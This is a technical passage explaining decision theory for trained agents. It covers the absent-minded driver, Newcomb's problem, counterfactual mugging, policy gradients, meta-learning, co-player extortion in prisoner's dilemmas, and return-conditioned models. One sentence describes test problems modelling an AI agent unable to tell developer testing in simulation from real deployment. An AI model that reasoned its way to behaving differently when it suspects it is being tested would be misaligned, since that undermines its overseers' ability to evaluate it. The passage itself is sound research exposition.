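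Exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If this is the first junction, driving on is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because the driver will exit at the second junction with probability 1/3. If this is the second junction, driving on is worth 1. Overall, driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as exiting. A causal reasoner who expects to follow the best policy therefore has no reason to depart from it.

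(The 8/5 is higher than the policy's return of 4/3 because it is an average over visits. Journeys that pass both junctions count twice, and the journeys that end in disaster count once.)

This result depends on how the driver assigns probabilities to the junctions. Philosophers call the expected-visit rule "thirding", after the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and halfers say 1/2. A halfer at a junction would divide the probability of each journey equally among its visits, and so would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so a causal reasoner with these beliefs would drive on instead of following the best policy.

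The result also depends on what the driver thinks the choice affects. The calculation above assumes that departing from the policy at one junction leaves the driver's behaviour at the other unchanged. Suppose instead that the driver keeps the expected-visit weights but assumes that any new probability would apply at both junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy this driver would not want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which returns 32/27, or about 1.19. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) reports that an evidential reasoner does better with a form of halving. Since every journey reaches a junction, a driver who uses it maximises 4p − 3p² again.

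Piccione and Rubinstein do not take a firm view on which way of reasoning is right. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and at the junction differ, but there is no paradox or inconsistency.

### Why the best policy always passes

The driver's indifference is an instance of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal reasoner with expected-visit beliefs never has a reason to depart from an optimal policy. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, gave a similar proof for agents that respond only to their current observation. (UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.)

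To see why it holds, suppose an agent becomes slightly more likely to choose act a instead of act b whenever it makes a certain observation. This changes its behaviour at every visit where it makes that observation. If the change in probability is a small number ε, the return changes by ε times the causal gain at each visit, added up over the expected visits. Changing two visits in the same episode also has a joint effect, but this is proportional to ε² and becomes negligible as ε shrinks. So

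slope of the return = expected visits × causal advantage of a over b,

where the causal advantage is an average using the expected-visit beliefs. If a had a positive advantage over an act the policy uses, a small shift towards a would raise the return, which is impossible if the policy is already the best.

We can check this with a driver who tosses a fair coin at each junction to decide whether to drive on or exit. He expects to visit 1½ junctions, so when he is at a junction, the probability that it is the first is 2/3 and that it is the second is 1/3. Driving on has an expected payoff of 2 and exiting has one of 4/3, so driving on is better by 2/3. Multiplying this advantage by the 1½ expected visits gives 1, which is the slope at p = ½ of 4p − 3p², the expected payoff of driving on with probability p at each junction.

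The result concerns whether an agent would keep to a policy, which is easier than finding one. At p = 2/3 the driver is indifferent between driving on and exiting, so causal reasoning gives no reason to drive on exactly two thirds of the time. Training could set p to 2/3, and a causal reasoner inside the trained policy would have no reason to change it.

### Policies that pass without being best

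The converse fails, because a policy can pass the causal test and still be poor. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 3. The expected return is now (1 − p) + 3p², and three policies pass:

| Chance of driving on | Expected return | Value of exiting now | Value of driving on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 11/12 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 3 | ½ | 3 |

A driver who expects always to exit sees no benefit in passing the first exit, because they would then just take the second. Changing both choices together would triple the return, but the causal test changes only one choice at a time. The policy in the middle row therefore passes the causal test, even though it has the lowest return of all.

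Gradient ascent has the same weakness. In this example, training moves towards always exiting if p starts below 1/6 and towards always driving on if p starts above 1/6. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the policies that pass are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the return, where no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the return to first order. These are the points where gradient ascent can stop.

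Some of these points are not even local optima. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn 5 by choosing "left" on one visit and "right" on the next, but it can't tell the visits apart. A third action earns nothing. Always taking the third action passes the causal test, because a single departure from it can never earn the 5. But if the agent chose "left" and "right" with probability ε/2 each, it would earn 5ε²/4 on average. The causal test misses this gain because the gain requires two departures in the same episode.

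Finding the best policy in such problems is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods for finding policies that causal reasoning endorses, even if they are not the best. Some of their 61 problems model an AI agent that cannot tell whether it is being tested in simulation by its developers or acting in the real world. A commercial solver for finding the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods, and found policies with returns at least as high.

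*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the connection to several agents by showing that a set of policies passes when each one is such a stopping point with the others held fixed. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

### Which visits earn credit

An ordinary policy gradient can find the driver's best policy, although it trains an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In both problems the return depends on two samples from the same policy. For the driver, let p be the probability of driving on at the first junction and q the probability at the second. The expected return is 4p − 3pq, so its slope is 4 − 3q in p and −3p in q. When the probabilities are equal, the slopes add to 4 − 6p, which is zero at the best policy, p = 2/3.

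The policy gradient includes both slopes because the driver takes both actions during the episode, and the update has a term for each. If the trainer credited only the action at the first junction, the update would follow 4 − 3p, which is always positive, and the driver would learn to drive on every time and earn 1. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor samples an action in a private simulation, and the update omits the response slope because it has no term for that action.

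### The agent that may be the simulation

The agent inside the episode may still be able to take the simulation into account. If the predictor runs an exact simulation, the simulated agent has the same thoughts as the real one, so an agent facing the boxes can't tell which it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces this argument to several earlier writers, including Radford Neal, Scott Aaronson and Taylor.

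Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal reasoner takes one box. It would do the same at any probability of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001.

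The equation for the slope applies here too. The agent makes the choice twice, and 2 × $499,500 is $999,000, which is the difference in return between always taking one box and always taking both.

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. We can model it as simulating the agent half the time and otherwise filling the box at random. If we weight by expected visits, the agent has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation, so one-boxing is better by about $332,667. Multiplying this by the 1½ expected visits again gives the difference between the policies, $499,000.

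A causal reasoner could even pay in counterfactual mugging. If Omega simulates the agent when the coin lands heads to find out whether it would pay, an agent that seems to see tails may be that simulation. It is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, just as it did before the toss. The agent makes the same choice as an updateless agent while using all the information it has.

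The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about what happens outside the simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers an agent that cares only about its own fate. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, whatever the agent chooses, so such an agent should decide as if it were real and take both boxes. The paper replies that people change from minute to minute, so this attitude would also imply not caring about one's own future self. For a trained policy, whether the simulated run has a reason to take one box depends on what training has taught the policy to pursue. It has one if the policy aims at the return of the real episode, but not if each run cares only about a reward that it will itself receive.

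When the simulation is private, the ordinary policy gradient still pushes the policy toward taking both boxes, so repeated updates would tend to weaken either the agent's reasoning about simulations or the effect of that reasoning on its choice.

### How far the argument extends

Many predictors don't run simulations. Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent can reason as if its predictor did. They describe the predictor or copy by a function F. For example, F(p) could be the probability that it cooperates if the agent cooperates with probability p. The agent can treat F as the result of a fixed number of independent simulations exactly when F and 1 − F can both be written as polynomials in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients.

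In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The same probability would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times before each decision, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

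The best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, passes the causal test and earns about 2.19. But always defecting, which earns about 2.08, also passes. So does cooperating with probability 0.36, the worst policy available, which earns about 1.68. Dorothea's beliefs about simulations can therefore justify the best policy to her, but they don't single it out.

If F is continuous but not a polynomial of the right kind, a series of simulation models can approximate it ever more closely, and some policies that pass in those models approach the best policies. If F is differentiable, the agent does not need simulations. Cooper and colleagues propose Generalised Generalised Thirding, a rule that weights each predictor or copy partly by how strongly its behaviour shifts when the agent's policy shifts. With these beliefs, every optimal policy passes. The rule is mathematically neat, but it may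 require Dorothea to think she is probably Theodora, who is a different person. Applying it also requires knowing the slope of the environment's response.

The approach can fail when F jumps. Suppose a predictor fills the closed box if and only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.9. The best policy is to one-box exactly 90% of the time, but no finite number of simulated choices could reliably distinguish 0.9 from 0.8999, and F has no slope there. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy pass. An agent's beliefs are "reasonable" in their sense if it takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that may exist and gives no probability to situations that cannot arise.

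It can also fail when the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently. In another of the paper's examples, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If they always make the same choice, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither.

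A causal reasoner will not keep to that policy. It expects the simulation to take neither box, so if it is the real agent, either box is worth $1.50 on average and costs $1. If it is the simulation, it is indifferent between the acts. So it takes a box and loses $1. Ordinary policy-gradient training with a shared random seed would find the best policy, which is to take neither box, because taking a box always returns −$1 and taking neither returns 0. But an agent trained to follow that policy would abandon it if it began to reason causally about its situation.

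## Policies that learn within an episode: meta-learning and in-context reinforcement learning

A trained policy can itself learn. In meta-learning, a trainer trains one system on many tasks so that the resulting policy learns each new task as it goes along. If the policy learns by trial and error using its memory or prompt, while its weights stay fixed, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The training process and the policy's own learning process can treat predictors and copies differently.

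### Slow weights and fast memory

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning. Both used recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from one step to the next. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the aim with mazes. An agent trained in a single maze learns the way through it, while an agent trained on many learns a strategy for exploring new ones.

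At the start of each training episode, the trainer draws a task at random and resets the network's memory, without telling the network which task it has. At each step the network receives its last action and the result, including any reward, and computes

(action probabilities, new memory) = f(last action, last result, old memory).

The weights determine f and stay the same throughout the episode. After a batch of episodes, the optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the average return. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, and the network learns only through changes in its memory.

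In meta-learning the optimizer finds the inner learning rule, whereas in population-based training, which also has two levels, a programmer writes it. The rule that the optimizer finds may not resemble the optimizer's own. For example, a policy gradient makes small changes to a network over thousands of episodes, but the trained network may change its behaviour completely after one surprising reward.

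Trainers can also produce such a learner by accident. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory, learning from one long stream of data, must repeatedly revisit some memory states. The stretches between these visits then act like separate tasks, and the trainer has little control over what the network learns to learn.

### Two pulls

Suppose an agent gets two pulls on a machine with two arms. Arm B always pays 0.5. Arm A pays either 1 or nothing. Before the episode starts, a fair coin flip that the agent can't see sets arm A's chance of paying to 0.9 or 0.1 for the whole episode.

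| Policy | Return if A is good | Return if A is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A twice | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A first, then A again only after a win | 1.76 | 0.56 | 1.16 |

The optimizer scores each policy over both coin results, so it favours the third. The policy is only in one episode, where it has to learn from the result of the first pull. After a win, the probability that A is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so pulling A again is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a loss, pulling A again is worth only 0.18, so B is the better choice.

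Nobody has to program this calculation. In 1,000 episodes that start with arm A, the first pull wins about 500 times, and A is good in about 450 of those. If the network pulls A again after all 500 wins, it wins about 410 times, or 82% of the time. This frequency matches the Bayesian answer, so an optimizer that reinforces whatever earned reward after a win will build that answer into the weights. Ortega and colleagues describe such training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

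### Why the optimum updates like a Bayesian

The argument is simplest for prediction. Suppose that a network has to predict each observation in a sequence, and that its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to what actually came next. The trainer draws a hidden task θ with probability P(θ), but the network sees only the observations. Averaged over all tasks, the penalty is lowest when the network predicts

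P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. This is what a Bayesian would predict after starting with the trainer's probabilities and updating on the past.

The network can predict directly from its memory without computing the sum, because training has done that work in advance. Ortega and colleagues call this Bayesian update "amortized". To predict a coin of unknown bias, for example, a Bayesian needs only the number of heads and tails so far. If every bias was equally likely at first, the probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

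When a network acts, the decision rule it learns depends on how the trainer scores it, even if the tasks stay the same. Rewarding the return leads to the Bayes-optimal policy, which starts with A in the two-pull task because the result is informative. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to imitate experts who know the hidden task. This produces Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. In the two-pull task, a Thompson sampler starts with A only half the time, and after winning with A it still switches to B 10% of the time. Its average return is 1.064, compared with 1.16 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

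*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) applies the same idea to risk. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only its expected return. Changing the meta-training procedure produced agents that were sensitive to risk, or that acted differently when they recognised they lacked knowledge. In the two-pull task, an optimizer that scored each policy by its worse coin result would select the policy that chooses B twice, which never earns less than 1.00.

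### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesians

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, longer versions of the two-pull task. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten networks per task, using a policy gradient for the bandits.

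In the prediction tasks, the trained networks' predictions were nearly identical to those of the Bayesian agents. In the bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards instead of individual choices, and the totals were nearly identical too.

They then compared the internal states of a trained network and a Bayesian agent that had been given the same history. They trained another network to translate one's state into the other's. If the translation is good, the second agent should produce the right output from the translated state. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but translating in the opposite direction was less accurate in some tasks.

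Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the trained networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian predicting coin tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. A trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, and then no translation from the single Bayesian state can recover which sequence the network received.

A match between internal states is weak evidence by itself. Even untrained networks often did well on this measure, probably because a large random network tends to give each history a distinct internal state. The match in outputs after translation is more informative. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it, and say that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks.

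None of the 14 tasks was policy-dependent, so CDT, EDT and updateless choice recommend the same behaviour in all of them. The experiment therefore can't show which of the three a trained network follows.

### Adding a mugging clause

A small addition to the two-pull task separates them. After the second pull, the environment reveals the coin result. If A was bad, it asks the agent for 0.2. If A was good, it gives the agent a prize of 1, but only if the agent's policy would have paid had A been bad. Let p be the probability that the policy pays when asked, and q the probability that the predictor responds to. If the agent plays the two pulls as well as possible, its average return is

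1.16 + ½q − 0.1p.

When the predictor responds to the policy that is acting, q equals p, and a policy that always pays earns 1.56 while one that always refuses earns 1.16. Selecting among whole policies therefore rewards paying. An evolution strategy, for example, would favour candidates that pay if the predictor responds to each candidate separately.

By the time the agent gets the request, it knows that A was bad and that it will not get the prize. A policy that updates on this and reasons causally compares losing 0.2 with losing nothing, and refuses. An evidential reasoner refuses too, as in the original counterfactual mugging. (A causal reasoner might still pay if it thought it could be a simulation run by the predictor.)

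The best policy therefore updates on the first pull but responds to the request as if it had not seen the coin. In an ordinary bandit task, each act in the best plan is also the best act at the point where it is taken. Training on such tasks gives the same reward to a network that follows the best plan and to one that updates and then picks the best act, but with the mugging clause their rewards differ.

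The training method also matters. If the predictor draws its own sample, an ordinary policy gradient follows only the action slope of −0.1 and trains the network to refuse. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit networks would presumably have learned to refuse if their tasks had included such a clause, even though paying would have earned them more.

### What a network that pays might be doing

Suppose an optimizer has produced a network that pays. Its behaviour fits updateless choice, but several kinds of computation could be behind it:

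- The network may have a fixed habit. Its weights link the request directly to paying, and it would pay even if the prize were tiny.
- It may be carrying out a precomputed commitment. If the environment announces the payment and the prize at the start of the episode, the network can settle then whether it will pay, store the answer in memory and later act on it without reconsidering.
- It may reason explicitly about policies. When the request comes, it works out what paying and refusing would earn across both coin results, and follows the better policy.

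If the payment and prize were always the same in training, all three would earn the same return, so the return would not push the optimizer toward any one of them. Explicit reasoning is the most flexible, but a habit may be easier for a small network to learn.

Researchers could tell them apart by changing the terms. With a fair coin, paying is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than the payment, so a network that still pays 0.2 for a prize of 0.1 probably has a fixed habit. Announcing the terms only when the network is asked to pay would rule out a commitment made earlier in the episode.

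A network could pass both tests with the shortcut "pay if the prize is larger than the payment", which is correct for a fair coin. Testing it with a biased coin would expose the shortcut. If A is good in only one episode in ten, a payment of 0.2 is worthwhile only for a prize above 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.8. If a network trained only on fair coins learned the new odds and then paid only above this threshold, it would probably be weighing both coin results.

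Mikulik and colleagues' translation method might help here too. A network that reasons explicitly about policies must keep track of what it would have earned if A had been good, even after learning that A was bad, while an agent that simply updates doesn't need that information.

### The reverse case

A policy can also learn to one-box even though its weights come from a method that trains two-boxing. Suppose a policy gradient trains a network on ordinary bandits, and the network learns to repeat whichever action has earned more reward so far in the episode. The trainer then freezes the weights and gives the network many rounds of Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. In each round, the predictor samples independently from the network's current policy. If that policy one-boxes with probability q, the average reward is 10q for one-boxing and 5 + 10q for two-boxing.

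Suppose the network one-boxes 90% of the time for the first ten rounds and 10% of the time for the next ten. Its history then resembles the pooled experience of two such policies in the discussion of policy gradients. One-boxing has the higher overall average (8.2 against 6.8), so the network starts to one-box, even though two-boxing paid more within each block. If the trainer resumed the policy gradient on these same rounds, the update would train the network to two-box.

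This hypothetical case depends on several assumptions:

- The original training included no predictors. Otherwise the optimizer could have trained the network not to compare averages in this way.
- The network's behaviour changes during the episode. If it one-boxed with the same probability in every round, its history would favour two-boxing by 5 on average.
- The network compares simple averages and ignores how likely it was to one-box in each round.
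- The resumed training credits each act only with the reward from its own round. An act also changes the network's memory, which can change its later choices and therefore the later predictions. An update that included later rewards would count this effect, which might favour one-boxing.

An occasional high reward for two-boxing could make the network switch back from one-boxing, as happened to the ε-greedy agent. If the predictor correctly predicts each actual act, the network's history and the policy gradient both favour one-boxing, so the two levels no longer conflict.

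Ortega and colleagues describe a more careful way for an agent to learn from its own history. In their account of Thompson sampling, the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden task on what it observes but treats its own past acts as interventions, so it doesn't count them as evidence. This is correct in an ordinary task, because the agent chose its acts knowing only what it had observed about the task. But in Newcomb's problem, an act can be evidence about the agent's policy, and therefore about what is in the box.

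### Agents that treat their own acts as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that update on their own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent itself. Taking an action therefore changes how likely the agent thinks each universe is, which can change what it expects other agents to do.

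For example, suppose an agent plays Soares and Fallenstein's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. In both universes, the players choose independently.

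If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, just as a win on arm A made it 90% likely that A was good. The agent then expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.82, compared with 0.18 if it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. An agent that treated its own act as an intervention would put the copy's probability of cooperating at 0.5 either way. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

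In this example the choice depends entirely on how the agent's beliefs about itself are linked to its beliefs about others. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are reasonable because similar agents are common, for instance when several AI systems come from the same base model. They also prove that a prior that gives simpler universes a higher probability always links an agent's policy to its environment. Under such a prior, a universe that contains two copies of one program is more probable than one that contains two unrelated programs of the same length, because it is simpler to describe.

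They also prove that when such agents play a game repeatedly, and each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. But the beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, two agents could go on cooperating because each believes that if it defected, the other would too, and neither ever finds out whether this is true.

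The cooperation here comes from the policy's own reasoning. No training optimizer has selected for it, and the agent would defect if it reasoned causally from the same beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues built evidential reasoning into the agent, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it suits current models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Their theorems describe how such an agent would behave but don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

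### Learning to shape a co-player

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to play the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the Kimi K2.6 experiment, so cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Each network played half its episodes against another learning network and half against a simple program. The program cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of opponent they had and had to work it out from the moves.

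Weis and colleagues trained networks with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and with a method they call predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole interaction, including its own actions, and then makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely. With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other.

In two control experiments, the networks defected against each other instead of cooperating. In one, Weis and colleagues told each network which opponent it was facing. In the other, they removed the simple programs, so the networks trained only against each other.

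To explain these results, Weis and colleagues first trained a network only against the simple programs. It learned to identify its opponent and find the best response within the episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the benefit.

A simple extorter might cooperate with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Cooperating costs the partner 1 now, but it raises the extorter's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.6, which is worth 1.2 to the partner. A partner that adapts will therefore learn to cooperate. The partner then earns 0.2 per round, while the extorter earns 1.4. In the experiment, the extorters trained with A2C earned about 1.25 and those trained with PPI about 0.9, both more than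 the networks they exploited.

In the last stage, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more as an episode went on, and the weight updates then reinforced this cooperation. The PPI networks ended up cooperating. The A2C networks also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

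The cooperation thus depends on both adaptation within an episode and weight updates across episodes. Because the networks adapt within an episode, their co-players can influence them, and the co-players learn how to do so through the weight updates. The two control experiments support this explanation. Both kept the weight updates but removed the need to work out who the opponent was, and cooperation disappeared.

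None of this requires evidential reasoning or whole-policy selection. A network's move in one round causes changes in its co-player's later moves, and a policy gradient credits the move with the rewards that follow. In A2C, each network simply treats the other as part of its environment. (A perfect causal reasoner that knew the game would end after 100 rounds would defect in the last one, and by working backwards might defect throughout. Weis and colleagues expect 100 rounds to be enough for their small networks to behave as though the game had no end.)

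PPI is harder to interpret. It estimates an action's value by predicting what will happen given that the network takes it, and it learns to predict from data pooled across all earlier phases of training. The network's action could therefore become evidence about what its co-player will do, much as pooling made one-boxing look better in the reverse case. But A2C has no such predictive model and still produced cooperation in the mixed population, so cooperation doesn't require an evidential link.

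In a single round against an exact copy, a network has no later moves to influence. If it still cooperated, it might be carrying over behavior it learned in the longer game, or it might have learned to treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's.

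## Models trained to predict, then used to choose

The optimizers discussed so far mostly favour policies that earn high returns. A developer can also train a model only to predict recorded behaviour, then use its predictions to choose actions. The optimizer in this case reduces prediction error and treats any recorded outcomes only as more data to predict. A model that accurately predicts a gambler's ruinous bets scores as well as one that accurately predicts an expert's moves. The system's choices therefore depend on who produced the recordings and on how the developer turns predictions into actions.

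### Asking for a high return

The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on recorded episodes. Each step of a recording lists the return still to come, the state and the action, and the network learns to predict the action from everything before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the user then picks a target return, lets the model fill in the actions, and lowers the target after each step by the reward received. The transformer isn't essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller, simpler network matches it on most of a standard set of movement tasks.

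With unlimited data, the model learns

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where s is the state, a the action and g the requested return. It starts from how often the recorded agents took each action and gives more weight to actions that often led to g.

Suppose a gamble returns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe act returns 50. The recorded agents chose each half the time. In 1,000 episodes, about 50 returned 100, and the agent gambled in all of them. A model asked for a return of 100 will therefore always gamble, which returns only 10 on average. More data won't help, because the model already predicts correctly that agents who got 100 had gambled.

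Neither CDT nor EDT recommends the gamble. EDT compares the expected return given each act, which is 10 for the gamble and 50 for the safe act. Requesting a return reverses the conditional probability, so the model produces the act that is likely given that return. A developer could get EDT's choice from the same recordings by training a model to predict the return from each act and choosing the act with the highest predicted return.

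In Newcomb's problem, the target return can determine whether the model one-boxes or two-boxes. In Bell and colleagues' version, taking both boxes returns 15 when the closed box is full. If the recordings include every outcome, a model asked for 15 therefore two-boxes. A predictor that responds to this policy leaves the closed box empty, so the model gets 5. If asked for 10, the model one-boxes and gets 10.

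### When the model can deliver

Two analyses in 2022 worked out when such requests succeed. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved that the resulting policy comes close to the requested return if the environment is nearly deterministic, the requested return is common enough in the data, and the target falls at each step by exactly the reward received.

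Choosing a better target can't always make up for randomness. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, one act succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the recorded agents took the better act in only 10% of episodes. Successes from each act therefore make up 9% of all episodes, so a model asked for success picks each act half the time and succeeds in only 50% of episodes. The only other possible request is for failure, which gives a worse result.

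Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that a model can reliably meet a target only if knowing that an episode met it gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. A return of 100 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups so that an episode's group gives no information about luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. The gambles could form one group with an average of 10, and the safe acts another with an average of 50. Asking for the higher average would then select the safe act.

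They tested ESPER on three tasks where the best possible average score is 1. In a simple gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02. The scores were 0.99 and 0.80 in Connect Four, and 0.81 and 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists later remedies for the same problem, including one that conditions on an action's advantage.

Another weakness appears even when luck plays no part. Suppose one recorded run earns 10 and then 2, another earns 4 and then 6, and both pass through the same state after the first step. The best plan combines the first half of the first run with the second half of the second and earns 16. A model asked for 12 repeats the first run, because after earning 10 its remaining target is 2. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, instead reset the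 target at each step to the highest return recorded from the current state. That target would be 6 at the second step, so the model would earn 16. In the gamble example, though, the highest recorded return is 100, so the simplest form of this rule would still select the gamble.

### Retraining on successes

Developers often keep only a model's successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that exact imitation never lowers the success rate in an ordinary environment. But improvement can be very slow. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the original policy picks each equally often, one round of training raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

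The guarantee depends on how the developer defines success. One safe definition counts each episode as a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the gamble example, a return of 100 would always count and a return of 50 would count half the time. One round of imitation would cut the share of gambles from a half to a sixth. If only returns above 60 counted, the model would learn to gamble every time. Russo finds that raising the threshold can speed up improvement at first, but that very high thresholds favour volatile options with low average returns.

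Russo also proves that if the developer collects new data after every small update, imitating successes updates the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE. The optimizer still only reduces prediction error, but the developer's choice of training episodes makes its updates follow a policy gradient.

This can lower the average return in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a model one-boxes half the time, the predictor draws its own sample from the model, and an episode counts as a success with probability return/15. One-boxing then succeeds a third of the time and two-boxing two thirds of the time. After one round of imitation, the model one-boxes only a third of the time. Once the predictor responds to the new policy, the average return falls from 7.5 to about 6.7. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the environment to stay the same when the policy changes.

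Retraining corrects one mistake that prediction introduces. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won. A model trained to predict these players and asked for a win chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest. It therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although after a diamond it would correctly play the other two.

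Each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy in ordinary environments of this kind. They also trained a small Decision Transformer on every possible game of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. When it moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

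### Taking one's own output as evidence

A predictor can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

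The model predicts the expert correctly. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has chosen, it predicts the prize with certainty. If the model makes the choice itself, it opens a box at random and still predicts the prize with certainty, even though its own choice, unlike the expert's, isn't evidence of where the prize is.

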